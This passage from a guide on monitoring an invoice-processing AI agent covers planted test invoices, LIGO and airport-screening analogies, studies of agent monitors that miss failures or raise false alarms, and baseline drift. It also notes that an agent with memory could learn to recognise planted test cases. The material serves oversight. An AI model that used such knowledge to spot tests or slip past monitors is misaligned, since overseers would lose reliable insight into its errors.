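To find out whether the suppliers caused a change in the agent's behaviour, the team can rerun a fixed set of known-answer cases and check the agent's results on known cases planted among the live invoices. If the agent handles the fixed cases differently than before, the suppliers can't be the cause.

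| Frozen cases in the test environment | Planted cases in live work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same results | Same results | The real invoices have changed |
| Same results | Different results | A live tool, data source or server has changed |
| Different results | Different results | The model, the instructions or a shared tool has changed |
| Different results | Same results | The test environment has changed |

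The team should compare tool calls and timings as well as decisions. It should also run each case several times, because a single changed decision may be due to chance. Identical results don't prove that the agent is unchanged. If it has begun to misread Portuguese invoices and all the known cases are in English, anyone relying on the first row will wrongly blame the suppliers, so someone still needs to look at a sample of the newly held invoices.

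### Planting known cases in live work

Suppose the team adds ten mismatched invoices each day to the 500 that arrive. If a fault makes the agent miss 5% of mismatches, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten on the first day, and a 92% chance of missing at least one within five days. The team should also plant some correct invoices, as in the earlier test sets.

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways physicists plant a test signal in LIGO's data. A software injection adds the signal to recorded data, which is easy enough to repeat many times. A hardware injection moves one of the detector's mirrors, for example with the pressure of laser light, and so tests everything from the mirror to the final analysis. For the invoice agent, the equivalent of a hardware injection is to email a PDF to the address that suppliers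 use. If the team only gave the comparison tool two totals, the test would miss faults in the mail system, the document reader and the order lookup.

Most of LIGO's planted signals are not secret. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) explains that the observatory catalogues them so that researchers can exclude them, although the loudest long-lasting ones can spoil a stretch of data for other searches. The invoice team needs a similar catalogue, because forgetting to exclude its ten planted mismatches would raise the apparent hold rate from 4% to 5.9%, almost exactly the change in the worked example.

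Blind injections test people as well as equipment. In the challenge described in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the analysts didn't know how many signals, if any, the organisers had planted. The analysts in the 2010 test mentioned earlier didn't know either, and according to LIGO, the organisers kept the answer in an envelope until the searches were complete.

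According to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*, that test took up time on several robotic telescopes and a space telescope, which photographed the sky in search of an afterglow that could not exist. Outdated software had also mistakenly reversed the planted signal's sign in one data stream. Biwer and colleagues write that LIGO made no blind injections in the upgraded detectors' first observing run and planned none for later runs.

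Airports plant test items on a much larger scale. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed screeners' responses to about 1.2 million planted images of weapons and other banned items at one airport. The airport added these images to 2.9% of its X-ray scans. Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But screeners overall found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. This supports the earlier caution that real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

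Planted images also became less informative over time. In the first half-year, about 93 images per screener were enough to compare screeners reasonably reliably. By the eighth half-year, 189 were necessary, because most screeners found nearly all of them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. An agent with a memory could also come to recognise its planted invoices, so the team should keep generating new ones.

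Badly made test cases can be recognised as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. About a third looked wrong in some way, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. A screener could learn to spot the editing instead of the weapon. For the same reason, it is safer to plant a copy of a real invoice with one price changed than an invoice from an invented supplier.

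Planting test invoices in accounts work carries risks that neither physicists nor airports face. If the agent approves a planted invoice, a control it can't override must stop the payment. If it writes to the supplier, the message must go to the testers instead. Planted invoices that the agent escalates also take up staff time, and a clerk who knows about them may dismiss a strange but genuine invoice as another test.

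### Monitors that miss failures

Few published studies measure drift in agents doing real work. Most of the recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately change something and check whether a monitor detects the change.

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied agents that write a program for a task, improve it over several rounds and then let it run alone. The tasks were two arcade games, the survival game Craftax, adjusting the number of servers for an online service, and compiling a daily report in AppWorld. The agents were instructed to write checks that tested what their rules relied on, and many of the programs included them. The researchers then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible, and counted a failure when a program lost more than half its performance.

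The table covers programs written by OpenAI's Codex. It compares each program's own checks with a general monitor that learns the usual ranges of recorded variables from 20 normal runs, and with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the program's success count falls below half its usual average.

| Task | Failures missed by own checks | Failures missed by general monitor | Failures missed by success rule | General monitor's alarms when a changed program still worked |
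|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 5% | 7% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 18% | 9% | 58% |
| Server scaling | 64% | 0% | 8% | 52% |
| AppWorld report | 89% | 61% | Not available | 40% |
| Craftax | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

A check can miss a total failure if the failure keeps the check from running. One Seaquest program, whose task is to rescue divers by submarine, checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After the change, the divers swam away and the submarine never reached one. The check never ran, so it raised no alarm even though the program rescued nobody. Similarly, an invoice check that runs only after an order lookup would miss an agent that has stopped looking up orders.

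The general monitor is much like the baselines described above and, like them, reacts to many harmless changes. In every task except AppWorld, it raised an alarm on more than half of the changed programs that still worked. It rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed, except in Craftax, where it did so on 68% of days. Broader coverage increased false alarms. When Cao and colleagues had Codex record every object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

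The success rule worked better where it could be used. But an invoice agent can't check whether its approvals are right, so it is more like the AppWorld programs, which had no success count and where the general monitor missed most failures. Planted invoices partly solve this by giving the team a success count for at least the errors it has thought of.

Clearer instructions also helped Codex agents. When new agents were told that only a failed check would call them back, the share of failures they missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld, where their programs now compared the answers of independent tools. Three open models given the same instruction still missed 84–100% of their failures.

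Late detection mattered because the agents could usually fix the problem. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm. In a simulated ten-day run with a change before the fourth day, Seaquest programs kept 35% of their normal value if nobody called the agent, 46% with their own checks and 81% with the general monitor. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer, while keeping the programs' own checks, added only one percentage point to the 46%.

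The exact percentages deserve some caution because only four Codex programs with checks were tested on server scaling, and five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures. The programs also ran without a language model at each step, and a model might notice some changes that a fixed program can't.

Language models aren't necessarily good monitors, though. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a judging model caught 52.6% of agents' safety violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag about 190 of 500 sound invoices a day. Giving the model three steps of context raised its detection rate to 57.9%, but also raised its false-alarm rate to 47.1%. A keyword monitor caught 44.7% of violations, often too late, because it could react only when the agent used a dangerous tool.

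A statistical model of how each type of task develops did much better, catching 94.7% of unsafe runs with false alarms on 11.8% of safe ones. Judging by the published margins of error, the test included only about 38 unsafe runs and 34 safe ones. Even a false alarm rate of 11.8% would mean 59 false alarms a day on those 500 invoices, too many for most accounts departments.

### When the baseline itself is wrong

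A baseline describes what the agent usually does, which may be wrong. If the team records the baseline while a fault makes the agent compare each invoice with itself, the normal hold rate will be zero. Later telemetry will match the baseline because the fault hides every overcharge. The first alarm may come when a programmer fixes the comparison and the agent starts to hold invoices again.

The team should record a baseline only after the agent has passed its known-answer cases, and should store those results with the baseline. The team should also check any measure that never varies, such as a hold rate that is always zero. Its standard deviation is zero, so its z-score can't be calculated.

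Boston and colleagues propose a similar order for new systems: first find faults in how the parts fit together, then look for errors in individual tasks, and only then track reliability over time. They base the proposal on a system that was still at the first stage, so the later stages are untested.

Updating the baseline automatically creates another danger, but it can reduce false alarms when agents learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, including ten whose answers changed over time. Agents with a fixed memory fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, so agents sometimes have to change as the world does. When the agents learned, alarm limits set from an early period raised repeated false alarms. Limits based on the most recent 200 steps adjusted to the learning and avoided most of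 them.

The researchers then had one agent begin to give bad answers. When the change took ten steps, the moving limits detected it at once. When the change took 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the system stayed mostly within them, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor, but they demonstrate it only for control charts.

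An invoice agent could deteriorate in the same way. Suppose its hold rate falls by 0.01 points a day, from 4% to 2% over 200 days, because it misses more and more overcharges. The rate would never be more than about 0.16 points below a baseline made from the previous 30 days, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Its gap from the original baseline would eventually reach 2.3 standard deviations, and a cumulative sum would detect the decline much sooner.

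It makes sense to keep both the original baseline and a moving one. The moving baseline helps find sudden changes, and the original helps find slow ones. The team should replace the original only after somebody has explained the difference and the agent has passed its known-answer cases again. Planted cases also help, because their correct answers don't depend on how the agent behaved last month.

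### When to repeat the earlier phases

A new version needs a new baseline, but not every change justifies starting from the beginning. Which tests to repeat depends on what the change could affect. The company should write rules for deciding this in advance, perhaps along these lines.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every phase, from the clean cases onward |
| New instructions | Clean and noisy cases, replay, shadow mode and a short canary |
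| Repair to one tool | Tests of that stage, all clean cases, replay and a short canary |
| New company rule | New expected answers, then the same steps as for new instructions |
| New permission or higher payment limit | Cases for the newly permitted work, then approval of each action and a canary |
| New kind of invoice | Clean and noisy cases of that kind, replay if records exist, and a canary limited to it |

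Running the full sequence makes sense for a new model because the effects of changing models are hard to predict. The new model may read scans better but call fewer tools, or refuse requests that the old one accepted. Repairing the comparison tool has a narrower effect, but it can still expose a hidden fault elsewhere, so the clean cases have to test more than the comparison.

If the model's provider can update it without notice under the same name, the team should request a fixed version or, failing that, run the frozen cases every day. The team should treat an unexplained change in the results as a new version, and can return the agent to shadow mode until it passes again.

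Small updates can add up, so the team should compare each new version with the original baseline as well as the latest one. If the total change exceeds a limit the team set at the start, it should repeat the whole sequence.
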